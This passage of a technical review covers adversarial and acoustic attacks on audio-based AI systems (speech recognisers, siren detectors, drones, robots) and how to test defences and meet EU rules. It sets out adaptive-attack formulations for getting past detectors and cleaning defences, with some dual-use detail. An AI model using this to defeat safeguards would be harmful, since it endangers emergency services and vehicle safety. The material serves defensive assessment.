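One recovery takes several seconds. In that time, a drone flying at 2 metres per second would travel several metres and both sounds would change, so the defence seems better suited to hovering. It also assumes that the attacker's sound repeats exactly. Shor and colleagues argue that an attacker could not react instantly to the rotor changes, because sound takes time to travel. But an attacker who varied the sound from one cycle to the next would not need to react, though someone would have to test whether such a sound could still mislead the network.

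The study simulated how sound travels through the rooms, usually with no other noise present. It covered position in only two dimensions and assumed that the system already had the drone's orientation. The error figures are therefore a reason to test any real drone of this kind, but they don't reliably predict how badly it would perform.

### A robot that follows a sound

*Sound Adversarial Audio-Visual Navigation* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) simulated a robot that uses a camera and two microphones to find the source of a sound in an unfamiliar building. Such a robot might have to find a whistling kettle and turn off the stove. The attacker was a second sound source that could move, change its volume and switch between kinds of sound. It learned to hinder the robot as much as possible.

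The score gives 1 for reaching the target by the shortest route, 0.5 for taking a route twice as long and 0 for failing. These are the averages:

| Sound attacker | Ordinary robot | Robot trained with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 0.742 |
| Fixed behaviour | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Random behaviour | 0.388 | 0.557 |
| Learned behaviour | 0.389 | 0.552 |

The ordinary robot's score fell by almost half, but the attacker's learning did not add to the damage. A sound source that behaved at random, or kept to one kind of sound at one volume, lowered the score just as much. The first test for such a robot should therefore be whether it can still navigate while a radio plays in another room.

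The attacker never interfered with the camera, which could help the robot avoid walls but not choose which of two sounds to follow. Adding a sensor protects against a false sound only if the sensor provides the information that the sound has made unreliable.

Yu and colleagues found that training the robot with an attacker recovered part of the loss, but that too difficult an attacker made the robot perform slightly worse in quiet surroundings. They did not test the robot in a real building or with more than one attacker.

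### Sound that shakes motion sensors and cameras

Sound can also affect parts of a machine that are not designed to detect it. The motion sensors in drones and many vehicles contain a tiny mass on springs, and a circuit measures how the mass moves. Sound at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate, so the sensor registers movement that the machine did not make.

A fast vibration can look like a slow movement. If the sensor takes 1,000 readings per second and the mass vibrates at 5,001 Hz, the mass completes five full cycles and a thousandth of another between readings. The readings show only that extra thousandth, so the vibration looks like a sway at 1 Hz. A filter before the measurement can reduce this effect.

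Drones are especially exposed because they use their motion sensors to stay level, and some correct themselves 400 times a second. Even so, Zhang and colleagues consider the practical threat limited because the sound source has to be close and well aimed, and background noise and how the sensor is mounted affect the result. Pixhawk flight controllers, which many drones use, contain several motion sensors with different resonances, so a single tone is unlikely to disturb them all equally.

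Camera stabilisers shift the lens or image sensor based on readings from motion sensors. If sound creates a false reading, the stabiliser corrects for a shake that never happened and blurs the picture. The object detector may then miss an object or report one that isn't there. One attack in the review combines sound with a printed patch that causes an error only while the sound is playing, so a camera test in quiet surroundings would not reveal it.

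Sound can also disrupt a camera that has no stabiliser. For *Giving AI a Headache* (2026), Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues played tones of up to 200 Hz while a webcam filmed 100 pictures on a monitor. At 20 to 30 Hz and 155 to 180 Hz, the share of detections with at least 50% confidence fell by nearly 10%, probably because the webcam's light autofocus lens vibrated. The team suggests that low tones could work over longer distances than ultrasound, but they fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the vibration did not have to travel through the air. They also tested only one camera model.

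### Testing the whole vehicle

The assessor first writes down what counts as safe behaviour. For a car with an ambulance behind it, this might mean moving out of the ambulance's path at least two seconds before it arrives, without braking hard or entering a junction on red. The car also has to stay out of the emergency scene and drive on once the ambulance has passed. For a false siren, the assessor sets the strongest response that is still acceptable, such as slowing down gently.

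Next, the tester sets the vehicle to record the time and output of every stage, from the first detection to the first movement. The tests can start with recorded or simulated sensor data and then move to a closed track, with someone ready to stop the vehicle remotely. The first runs should be without an attack and should cover day and night, a stopped and a moving car, and ambulances both visible to the cameras and hidden from them.

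Testers then need to repeat the four attacks from the siren tests (suppression, false triggering, plain replay and masking) on the complete vehicle and add two more. The first combines a recorded siren with cheap flashing lights. The second aims a sweep of tones at the cameras and motion sensors through the air and, if an attacker could attach something to the vehicle, also through its body.

Each run gets two scores, one for the classifier and one for the vehicle. These invented results come from 40 runs with a real siren and masking noise:

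| | Car gives way in time | Car blocks the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Siren detected | 24 | 4 |
| Siren missed | 9 | 3 |

The classifier failed in 12 runs and the car in seven. In four of those seven, the classifier was right, so a better classifier would not have helped. In nine other runs, the classifier missed the siren but the car still gave way, probably because its cameras detected the ambulance. The tester should repeat those nine runs with the ambulance hidden, and again at night with its lights flashing, to find out whether the car gave way by luck. When the siren is a replayed recording, only the car's response can count as a failure.

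Switching off one sensor at a time shows which one kept an error from affecting the car's behaviour. The tester should also lengthen each false sound in steps, because smoothing and tracking may filter out a half-second siren but not a five-second one. The shortest sound that changes the car's behaviour is more informative than a pass or fail at one length. For real sirens, the equivalent measure is how much time is left before the emergency vehicle arrives once the car has moved clear. The tester records how much each attack shortens this time.

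The acceptable error for a drone depends on its surroundings. If it flies 1 metre from a wall, an error of 0.5 metres may be harmless but one of 1.5 metres may cause a crash, so the tester should compare the largest error with the clearance instead of averaging errors over the room. These flights should take place inside a net. The tester should attack the drone with steady and changing sounds while it hovers and while it moves, and record whether it lands or holds its position when its sensors give conflicting readings. For a robot that follows sounds, the tester should record whether it reaches the right source, how far it travels and whether it enters any area where it could hurt someone.

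## Choosing defences and testing them against an informed attacker

Defences can act at five points: at the microphone or on the channel, on the sound before it reaches the model, during training, in a check for suspicious inputs, or in a cross-check outside the model. No single defence prevents all the failures found by the tests in the previous sections. For example, training a siren detector to ignore perturbations does not protect it against a replayed siren, and an authenticated link to the server stops digital injection but not attacks played through a loudspeaker.

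Most defences do well in the experiments that introduce them. But attackers can read the same papers.

### Why old attacks prove little

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested eight defences for the small Whisper model against attacks built on the undefended model. The table gives word error rates on English speech for five of these defences.

| Defence | No attack | Standard gradient attack | Stronger gradient attack | Vocoder attack |
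|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Basic adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard (audio transformations) | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| Diffusion cleaning | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| Vote across numerical precisions | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Diffusion cleaning works very well against the standard gradient attack but is almost useless against the vocoder attack, which generates the speech anew instead of adding noise. Speech rebuilt without the attack's main loss term had an error rate of only 6.6%, so the vocoder itself does not explain the failure.

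The vocoder attack did not target any particular defence. An adaptive attack does, and it should therefore do at least as well. If a cleaning step C stands in front of the model f, and a detector gives each sound a suspicion score D, the attacker can solve

minimise L(f(C(x + d)), t) + βD(x + d) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The weight β sets how much priority the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages over many of them, just as an over-the-air attack averages over many rooms. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker computes gradients using a smooth approximation of that step, then checks the result on the real defence.

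A tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, though not its secret keys. A supplier can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing a leaked design may take years.

### Defences at the microphone and on the channel

Software after the microphone cannot easily undo an ultrasound attack, because the amplifier has already turned the ultrasound into an ordinary speech signal. A filter or cover has to block the ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier. This should barely affect recognition, since speech systems that take 16,000 samples per second use nothing above 8,000 Hz. Blocking it this way requires new hardware, so it does not protect devices already in use. Ultrasound sent through a tabletop may also bypass a cover.

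Software can instead look for traces of the attack. The squared term in the amplifier's response produces ½m² as well as the spoken command m, and some of the energy in ½m² lies at low frequencies, where natural speech has little. An attacker may be able to shape the command to weaken this trace, so the detector needs an adaptive test too.

An opaque cover or a bent sound channel defends against lasers by removing the line of sight to the microphone's membrane. To defend against digital injection, the recording device can sign its audio with a cryptographic key so that the server rejects streams from other sources. Signing does not affect accuracy, but ordinary telephone lines do not support it. It also does not stop attacks played through a nearby loudspeaker, because a genuine device signs whatever it records.

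### Cleaning the sound before recognition

Cleaning appeals to operators because they can add it without retraining the model, but it has to remove the perturbation without removing the information the model needs.

Simple filters give limited protection. Su and colleagues tested four against Mirage and Mute, their attack on sound event detectors. Resampling and smoothing helped most, while adding random noise did little. On the older CRNN detector, noise lowered the share of target frames that the attack changed from 81.8% to only 80.3%, and raised unwanted changes outside those frames from 5.2% to 9.3%. Su and colleagues did not adapt the attack to any of the filters.

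An ordinary speech denoiser is not enough either. When Nafez and colleagues put one in front of a medium Whisper model fine-tuned for Polish or Portuguese, attacks built on the public model still produced word error rates of 62% to 64%.

#### Neural audio codecs

A neural audio codec uses a neural network to compress sound. Its encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and the codec replaces each list with the nearest entry in a fixed table called a codebook. Each additional codebook encodes the difference that remains after the previous ones. A perturbation too small to change which entries are nearest disappears. Using few codebooks also loses detail in the speech, while using many may preserve the perturbation.

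Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three neural codecs and two conventional ones in front of two speech recognisers. These are the word error rates with perturbations of at most a thousandth of the loudest speech sample:

| Condition | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 base |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% |
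| Attack, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, then MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, then Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, then EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attack, then Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs removed most of the damage from the attack. At very low bit rates, MP3 and Opus made wav2vec 2.0 perform worse than it did under the attack alone.

The attack in the table did not account for the codec. Adapting the attack is difficult because a tiny change to the sound usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the gradient is zero. The standard workaround is to calculate the gradient as if the codec returned its input unchanged. Under this adapted attack, Whisper's error rate was only about 7% with each neural codec as a defence, even though the perturbation could be five times as large as before.

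An attacker who knows about the codec and can use a larger perturbation should do more damage, so the low error rate is due to a weak attack and is not evidence that the defence is strong.

Prescott and colleagues then gave the attacker a better approximation. Instead of choosing the entry nearest to a list r, their attack uses a weighted average of all entries eⱼ, with weights proportional to

exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ)

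As the attack proceeds, it lowers τ, which concentrates the weight on the nearest entry. The final test uses the real codec. This attack caused many more errors, especially with a small or moderate number of codebooks, and largely removed the advantage of the settings that had looked best. Prescott and colleagues did not tune how τ falls for each codec, so an attacker who did might do better.

#### Diffusion cleaning

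Diffusion cleaning first adds noise n to the sound x:

x′ = √a x + √(1 − a) n

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. A network trained to remove noise then reconstructs the sound in steps. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, so that the network restores only what belongs to natural speech.

The effect on ordinary accuracy varies widely. In the English test above, diffusion cleaning added 1.4 percentage points to the error rate without an attack. In Nafez and colleagues' test on the medium Whisper model, that rate rose from 9.6% to 23.1% for Polish and from 12.5% to 29.4% for Portuguese. Attacked speech still had error rates of 52% in Polish and 54% in Portuguese. A buyer would need a test in the languages the service handles.

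The reconstruction step in diffusion cleaning is slow and may add little protection. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared full diffusion cleaning with the noise step alone and found very close equal error rates under attack. They therefore trained a network to add noise that helps speaker verification. The network processes a 10-second recording in about 0.14 seconds, and they report that the defence also works against attackers who know about it. The result may not carry over to speech recognition, which needs the words as well as the voice.

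Strong cleaning can also erase the traces of synthesis that spoofing detectors rely on. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) therefore applies strong cleaning only when light cleaning noticeably shifts the detector's score.

### Training the model to resist attacks

Adversarial training attacks the model while it is learning and teaches it the correct answers for the attacked recordings. It looks for model weights that

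minimise the average of max L(x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct transcript, so the attacker tries to raise the loss, while the model is trained to lower it. Each training step includes a short attack, which makes training slow but adds no delay when the system is in use.

Many companies fine-tune a public speech recogniser and keep the result private. For this case, Nafez and colleagues developed TransferBreaker, which concentrates on attacks that an outsider could build on the public version. It trains on two kinds of perturbation, chosen at random. One comes from the public model alone, and the other combines the gradients of the public and private models. A further term in the loss penalises

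(1/m) ‖h_private(x + d) − h_public(x)‖²

where h gives the encoder's m features. This keeps the features of attacked speech close to those of the clean original.

| Training | No attack | Attack built on the public model | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% | Not given |
| Adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% | 45.0% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 43.1% |

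The first two columns average four models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. In the adaptive attack, the attacker trains a substitute model with TransferBreaker on other recordings, then uses that substitute to build perturbations. The adaptive column covers only three models, in Polish and Portuguese. On those same models and languages, attacks built on the public model gave TransferBreaker an error rate of 24.0%, so the adaptive attack raised the error rate by 19 points. It also cut TransferBreaker's lead over adversarial training from about 14 points to two.

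An attacker with full access to the private model produced error rates of 54.5% to 61.0%, about the same as with adversarial training. TransferBreaker therefore mainly helps against attackers who have only the public model. Such attackers are realistic, but an error rate of 28% is still far too high for an emergency line.

Training the medium Whisper model with TransferBreaker took 5.2 hours per pass through the data, compared with 2.9 hours for adversarial training and 0.4 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. The loss of accuracy on clean speech may matter less over the telephone. After mobile-telephone compression, all three TransferBreaker models tested on Polish made fewer errors than their ordinary counterparts, with Whisper's error rate at 15.6% instead of 17.8%.

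Nafez and colleagues tested only digital attacks that made the transcript wrong, with perturbations 27 dB below the speech. They did not test attacks that make the recogniser output a sentence chosen by the attacker, or attacks like the vocoder method, which defeated the other forms of adversarial training. Training against perturbations also does not remove a backdoor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for robots and similar machines, reports no dedicated defence against TrojanModel, an attack that plants a backdoor in a speech recogniser.

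### Randomly changing the numerical precision

The same speech recogniser can run in different number formats. A 32-bit format keeps more digits than a 16-bit one, and two common 16-bit formats round numbers differently. These small differences rarely change the transcript of ordinary speech, but they can disrupt a perturbation built for one format.

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, used this effect as a defence by choosing one of three formats at random for each recording. The defence requires no retraining and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy in most of their tests, though one English model's error rate rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

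The protection is weaker than the paper's phrase "robustness for free" suggests. On English speech, between 34% and 88% of attacks still produced the attacker's exact sentence, depending on the model and attack. With three formats, the system picks the one the attacker used about a third of the time, and an attacker who can play the recording repeatedly needs only one match.

The remaining attempts failed but could still have been harmful. On the models trained with CTC, the transcripts differed from the attacker's sentences by only 10% to 14% of words on average. The study did not measure whether the models recovered the correct transcript. In the comparison of eight defences, voting across precisions barely helped against attacks that only had to make the transcript wrong.

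### Detecting suspicious inputs

The same idea works better as a detector. Pizarro and colleagues run the recogniser in all three formats and calculate the average word error rate between the transcripts. A high average suggests an attack. The check took 0.08 seconds per recording with a CTC model, while an older detector that searches for the amount of noise needed to change the transcript took 7.36 seconds.

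Detection is measured as the chance that an attack gets a higher suspicion score than an ordinary recording, where guessing gives 0.5. On English speech, the precision check scored 0.75 to 0.98. DistriBlock, which looks for unusual uncertainty in the probabilities of the output tokens, scored 0.94 to 0.99 but needs access to those probabilities.

The adaptive attack optimised each perturbation for all three formats at once. It produced the attacker's sentence every time, and the precision check did no better than guessing. Pizarro and colleagues then combined the check with DistriBlock's uncertainty measure. In its strictest form, the combined detector still did little better than guessing, but evading it required far more noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over short segments, fell from 17–19 dB to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB.

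A person would easily hear noise that loud, which helps on a call with an attentive operator but not with an unattended alarm. The test covered only three German CTC models. It also ran only 1,000 optimisation steps per recording, so a longer attack might need less noise.

Other detectors compare the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole, or compare transcripts from several recognisers. *Safety in Embodied AI* cites MVP-EARS as an example of the second approach. Running more recognisers takes more computing time, and recognisers built from the same public model may make the same mistake.

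Checking whether a transcript sounds sensible is easy but unreliable. In one of Nafez and colleagues' examples, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a fluent subtitle credit thanking people for watching. CTC models more often broke words into obvious fragments.

The operator also has to decide what happens after an alert, since many alerts will probably be false. A bank can ask the caller another security question. An emergency service cannot hang up on a suspicious caller, so an alert should send the original audio to a person and stop software from acting on the transcript.

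### Signs of a misleading evaluation

These signs should make an assessor doubt a claim of robustness:

- Every attack in the test ignores the defence.
- Giving the attacker more information or a larger perturbation does not increase the damage.
- The attack still fails when the perturbation limit is so high that it could replace the original sound.
- The attacker's loss barely changes during optimisation. Prescott and colleagues used this sign to diagnose the weak codec attack.
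- A test of a random defence gives the attacker only one attempt.
- "Success" requires an exact phrase, and nobody checks whether the remaining outputs were correct or dangerous.
- A detector has a high overall score but no stated false alarm rate at the threshold the product will use.
- The evaluation omits ordinary accuracy, or measures it only on clean recordings in one language.

Adaptive tests vary in quality, so passing one does not by itself show that a defence works. This table shows which defence studies in this section included one.

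| Study | Adaptive test? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nafez and colleagues | Yes | Protection much weaker than against the public-model attack |
| Pizarro and colleagues | Yes | Attack always succeeded, but the combined detector forced loud noise |
| Prescott and colleagues | Yes, two | The stronger one largely removed the best settings' advantage |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | Defence reported effective |
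| Kayhan and Yan | Yes | Defence reported effective |
| Su and colleagues | No | Simple filters partly reduced the attack's success |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | No | A new general attack still defeated all eight defences |

Bai and colleagues tested their own defence, as did Kayhan and Yan. Someone with no stake in either defence should try to break it before a buyer relies on the published result. The rotor phase defence for drones also needs this independent testing.

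### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Certified robustness is a guarantee that covers every perturbation below a stated size, which avoids the search for ever stronger attacks. Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain it. The system adds different random noise to many copies of a sound, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

Let s be the noise level, meaning the standard deviation of the noise added to each sample. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. No perturbation smaller than

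R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change which label has the majority. The inverse-normal function Φ⁻¹ gives the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve at which a share p lies on one side. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.326.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original sound, and the perturbation moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, every copy with a different label lies beyond a flat boundary, and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards it. If 99% of the cloud is on the safe side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, and the attacker has to move the centre that far to tie the vote.

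#### A worked example

Take one second of sound at 16,000 samples per second, with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1. Let s = 0.01 and p = 0.99. Then

size of the sound: ‖x‖ = 0.1 × √16,000 ≈ 12.65

guaranteed radius: R = 0.01 × 2.326 ≈ 0.023

SNR at the radius: 20 log₁₀(12.65 / 0.02326) ≈ 55 dB

The guarantee covers only perturbations at least 55 dB below the signal. Su and colleagues' sound event attacks had average SNRs of about 14 to 20 dB. At 20 dB, the perturbation is about 54 times the guaranteed radius, and at 14 dB it is more than 100 times.

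More noise would enlarge the radius, but covering a 20 dB attack at the same p would require s to be about 0.54. The noise would then be nearly 15 dB louder than the sound, and the model would still have to classify 99% of the copies correctly.

The gap comes from the number of samples. Over 16,000 samples, the noise has a total size of about s × √16,000, or 126 × s, but the guarantee extends only to 2.326 × s. In a five-second recording, the gap is another 7 dB wider.

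#### Published guarantees for sound

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied the method to one-second clips of spoken commands. At s = 0.01, the system gave a correct answer with some guarantee for 92.7% of clips. The median radius was 0.032, or 72 dB below the speech. Their clips had about ten times the amplitude of the example above, so a similar radius was much smaller relative to the sound.

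The number of noisy copies limits these results. With 10,000 copies, a unanimous vote establishes with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least about 0.9993. The radius therefore cannot exceed 3.2s, a limit the median clip had already reached. A million copies would raise the limit to about 4.35s, a gain of less than 3 dB for 100 times as much computing.

A guarantee also depends on where the noise is added. At s = 0.02, Park and colleagues obtained guarantees with correct answers for 68.4% of environmental sounds when they added noise to spectrogram features, compared with 65.5% when they added it to the waveform. The first figure covers changes to the features, and a small change in the waveform may cause a large change in the features, so the higher figure does not mean better protection against altered sound.

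Processing applied after the noise is added can also affect the guarantee. When Park and colleagues limited samples to the range −1 to 1 after adding noise, the share of spoken commands with a correct, guaranteed answer fell from 92.3% to 80.1% at s = 0.0025. An assessor should check that the certificate covers the processing used in the product.

Even a large certified radius would not cover a replayed siren or, in most cases, speech rebuilt by a vocoder. Certified radii for audio are currently too small to justify removing any other safeguard.

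### Comparing cross-checks

None of the defences above reliably stops an informed attacker, so a dangerous action should also depend on something the attacker cannot control with the same sound.

| Cross-check | What the attacker must also defeat | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The visual evidence, for example with fake emergency lights or by blocking the view | Darkness, flare and vehicles hidden round a corner |
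| Several microphones | The expected differences in timing and loudness | One well-placed loudspeaker can satisfy all of them |
| Authenticated radio message | The signing key or an equipped emergency vehicle | Jamming, and emergency vehicles without the equipment |
| Read-back of a command | The user's confirmation | The attacker's loudspeaker may also say "yes" |
| Second authentication factor | The customer's device, or the customer's judgement | Theft, deception and weak recovery procedures |

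Given the weaknesses that PaniCar exposed, a camera may be more useful for checking whether a spoken command makes sense. For example, if the system hears a request to open a door, the camera could check whether anyone is standing there.

Using several microphones works well against attacks that reach only one of them, such as a laser or an injected stream. It can also reveal that a siren comes from inside the cabin. It protects much less against a loudspeaker on another car, because that sound does come from the road.

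An authenticated radio message is probably the strongest check in the table against false sirens. The emergency vehicle signs a message containing its position and the time, and other vehicles verify the signature. Without the time and position, an attacker could record a genuine message and replay it later or elsewhere. Vehicles must never treat the lack of a message as proof that no ambulance is coming, since an attacker can jam the signal and some ambulances may not have a radio.

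Read-back catches ordinary recognition errors as well as attacks, but adds a few seconds. It works best when the user confirms through a different channel from the one used for the command. If a machine asks "Unlock the door?" aloud and accepts a spoken answer, an attacker can play one prepared recording that contains both the command and the "yes". Requiring a button press instead means that someone must be at the machine. On an emergency call, the dispatcher can read the address back to the caller, who knows whether it is right. A command such as "stop" should take effect without waiting for confirmation.

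A second factor protects an account only if the customer can see what they are approving. A message that reads "Approve login" helps a fraudster who has the customer on the telephone, whereas "Pay €5,000 to a new recipient" gives the customer a chance to notice the fraud. Recovery procedures need equal protection, because otherwise an attacker can get around the second factor by reporting the device lost.

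#### Agreement can make missed events easier

If a car responds only when both its microphones and its camera detect an ambulance, an attacker has to fool both to fake an ambulance, but only one to hide a real one. If the car responds when either detects an ambulance, an attacker can fake one by fooling either, but has to fool both to hide a real one.

This is another reason to let a siren trigger mild responses on its own and to require agreement only for drastic ones, such as crossing a red light to clear a path. If two recognisers disagree about an emergency call, a person should step in, because either accepting or discarding the transcript could be dangerous.

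#### When two checks are not independent

Two checks are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. Separate hardware does not guarantee this. Two speech recognisers may come from the same public model, a storm may impair microphones and cameras together, and one stolen phone may give an attacker both a security code and recordings of the owner's voice.

An attacker can also cause technically unrelated failures at the same time. Ordinary road tests might show that false detections of sirens and flashing lights almost never occur together, but someone who wants to fake an ambulance will produce both. Multiplying the error rates from ordinary use would then badly underestimate the risk.

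To test for dependence between two checks, the assessor measures how often attacks that fooled the first also fool the second. If the second fails more often on these than on comparable attacks that the first stopped, the two share a weakness. The assessor then designs an attack to fool both at once, with the budget and number of attempts a real attacker would have. Fooling both together is sometimes harder than fooling each separately. For example, hiding the signs of synthesis in a cloned voice can make it less like the victim's.

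## What laws and standards require

The NIST and FIDO rules for voice authentication use numerical limits to define how much resistance to attack is enough. Most rules for emergency calls, alarms and vehicles instead require a process, such as a documented threat analysis, or state a principle, such as an "appropriate" level of security. Suppliers in these areas set the numbers themselves.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

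The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest technical duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fourth paragraph, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups as one way to achieve this. The fifth paragraph covers outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

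Adversarial audio clearly fits this definition, but a replayed siren doesn't, because a detector that labels it "siren" has made no mistake. The broader duty to resist interference by outsiders may still cover replayed sirens if the assessor counts the system's acceptance of every siren as a vulnerability.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum score. Suppliers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not explicitly require them to publish an attack success rate. It leaves measurement methods to later work, which the Commission must encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect the legal terms to machine learning research. It also distinguishes robustness against natural changes in the input, such as background noise,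 from robustness against an adversary.

### Which listening systems are high-risk?

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls" or set priorities for dispatching first responders, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a high-risk tool that transcribes a live call, checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker judge its severity. It also describes a tool that transcribes calls from panicked callers and picks out relevant keywords, which is not high-risk because it does not evaluate or classify the call.

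Both tools could contain the same speech recogniser, and dropping the "not" from "he is not breathing" could mislead a call-taker using either one. The difference between the tools is also small, since the high-risk tool detects keywords too. If the transcription tool showed "not breathing" in red at the top of the screen, it would arguably be classifying calls. The Commission's interpretation may still change, because the guidelines it published in May, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), are not final.

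The Commission also treats a wildfire system that automatically dispatches emergency services as high-risk. By the same reasoning, a gunshot detector that automatically sends a police patrol is probably high-risk too.

Voice authentication is mostly outside the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Biometrics* excludes systems that verify a customer who phones a bank or a resident who speaks at the entrance to a building. A call-centre system that infers from a caller's voice whether they are angry is high-risk, so a bank could face stricter duties for detecting customers' anger than for verifying their identity.

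Comparing callers' voices with recordings of known fraudsters is harder to classify. Matching voiceprints against a database is high-risk when the speakers are not actively involved. Checking faces at a stadium entrance against a list of banned visitors is not high-risk, because the visitors step in front of the camera themselves. Screening callers for fraudsters resembles both cases, because a fraudster chooses to phone the bank but may not be actively involved in the voice matching.

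#### Vehicles, machines and alarms

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which belong to a group of products that already have their own EU safety laws. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, those laws are to incorporate corresponding requirements later. The Omnibus also moved machinery into this group and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules.

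Whether an AI system in a product is classified as high-risk depends partly on whether it is a safety component. The Omnibus excludes from that category systems used only for convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A voice command that changes a machine's display language is therefore not a safety component, but one that stops the blade is. A wireless alarm does not become high-risk merely because an outside body has to assess its use of the radio spectrum.

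#### When the duties start

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including emergency call triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new machinery requirements must also apply by August 2028.

A supplier that has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An emergency centre that buys a triage system in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 15 applies, so the buyer needs to put any robustness requirement in the contract.

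Two other provisions affect what evidence an assessor will see. A product that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The preamble to the Omnibus limits this to requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, so the assessor should check whether that declaration covers attacks on the model or only ordinary software security. Component suppliers must agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A company that builds on a small public sound model may therefore have no right to its developer's help, even though attackers can download the same model.

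### European standards that do not exist yet

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A supplier that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

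The draft standard most relevant to adversarial audio is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers data poisoning and adversarial examples and provides "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions. It went out for formal comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. But DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the draft as "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to state how many masked sirens a detector may miss. A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, describes the requirements in prEN 18229-2 as high-level and applicable across sectors.

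Outsiders have found it hard to follow the drafting of EU standards for AI. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman asked the European Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Vehicle safety and cybersecurity standards

UN Regulation 155 is binding in the EU and in other countries that apply it, but not in the United States. Before an authority approves a new type of vehicle, the manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to that vehicle type and test its protective measures. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the data a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Holding a loudspeaker near a microphone used to detect sirens is closely similar, but the list does not seem to mention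 it.

Manufacturers often use ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) to assess and manage the risk of attack. The engineer identifies what needs protecting, such as the correctness of a siren warning, and the harm that would result if an attacker compromised it. The engineer then describes the paths an attacker could take, rates how feasible each one is, and combines this rating with the severity of the harm to determine the risk. The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept that risk.

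ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. Such a weakness is called a functional insufficiency, the term NHTSA used in its July 2026 letter. Engineers look for conditions that trigger the weakness, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Cybersecurity threats are outside the standard's scope, so ISO 21448 applies if a passing lorry drowns out a siren, but ISO/SAE 21434 applies if someone plays a recording of the lorry to hide the siren. When separate teams handle the two standards, each may assume that the other has tested the noise.

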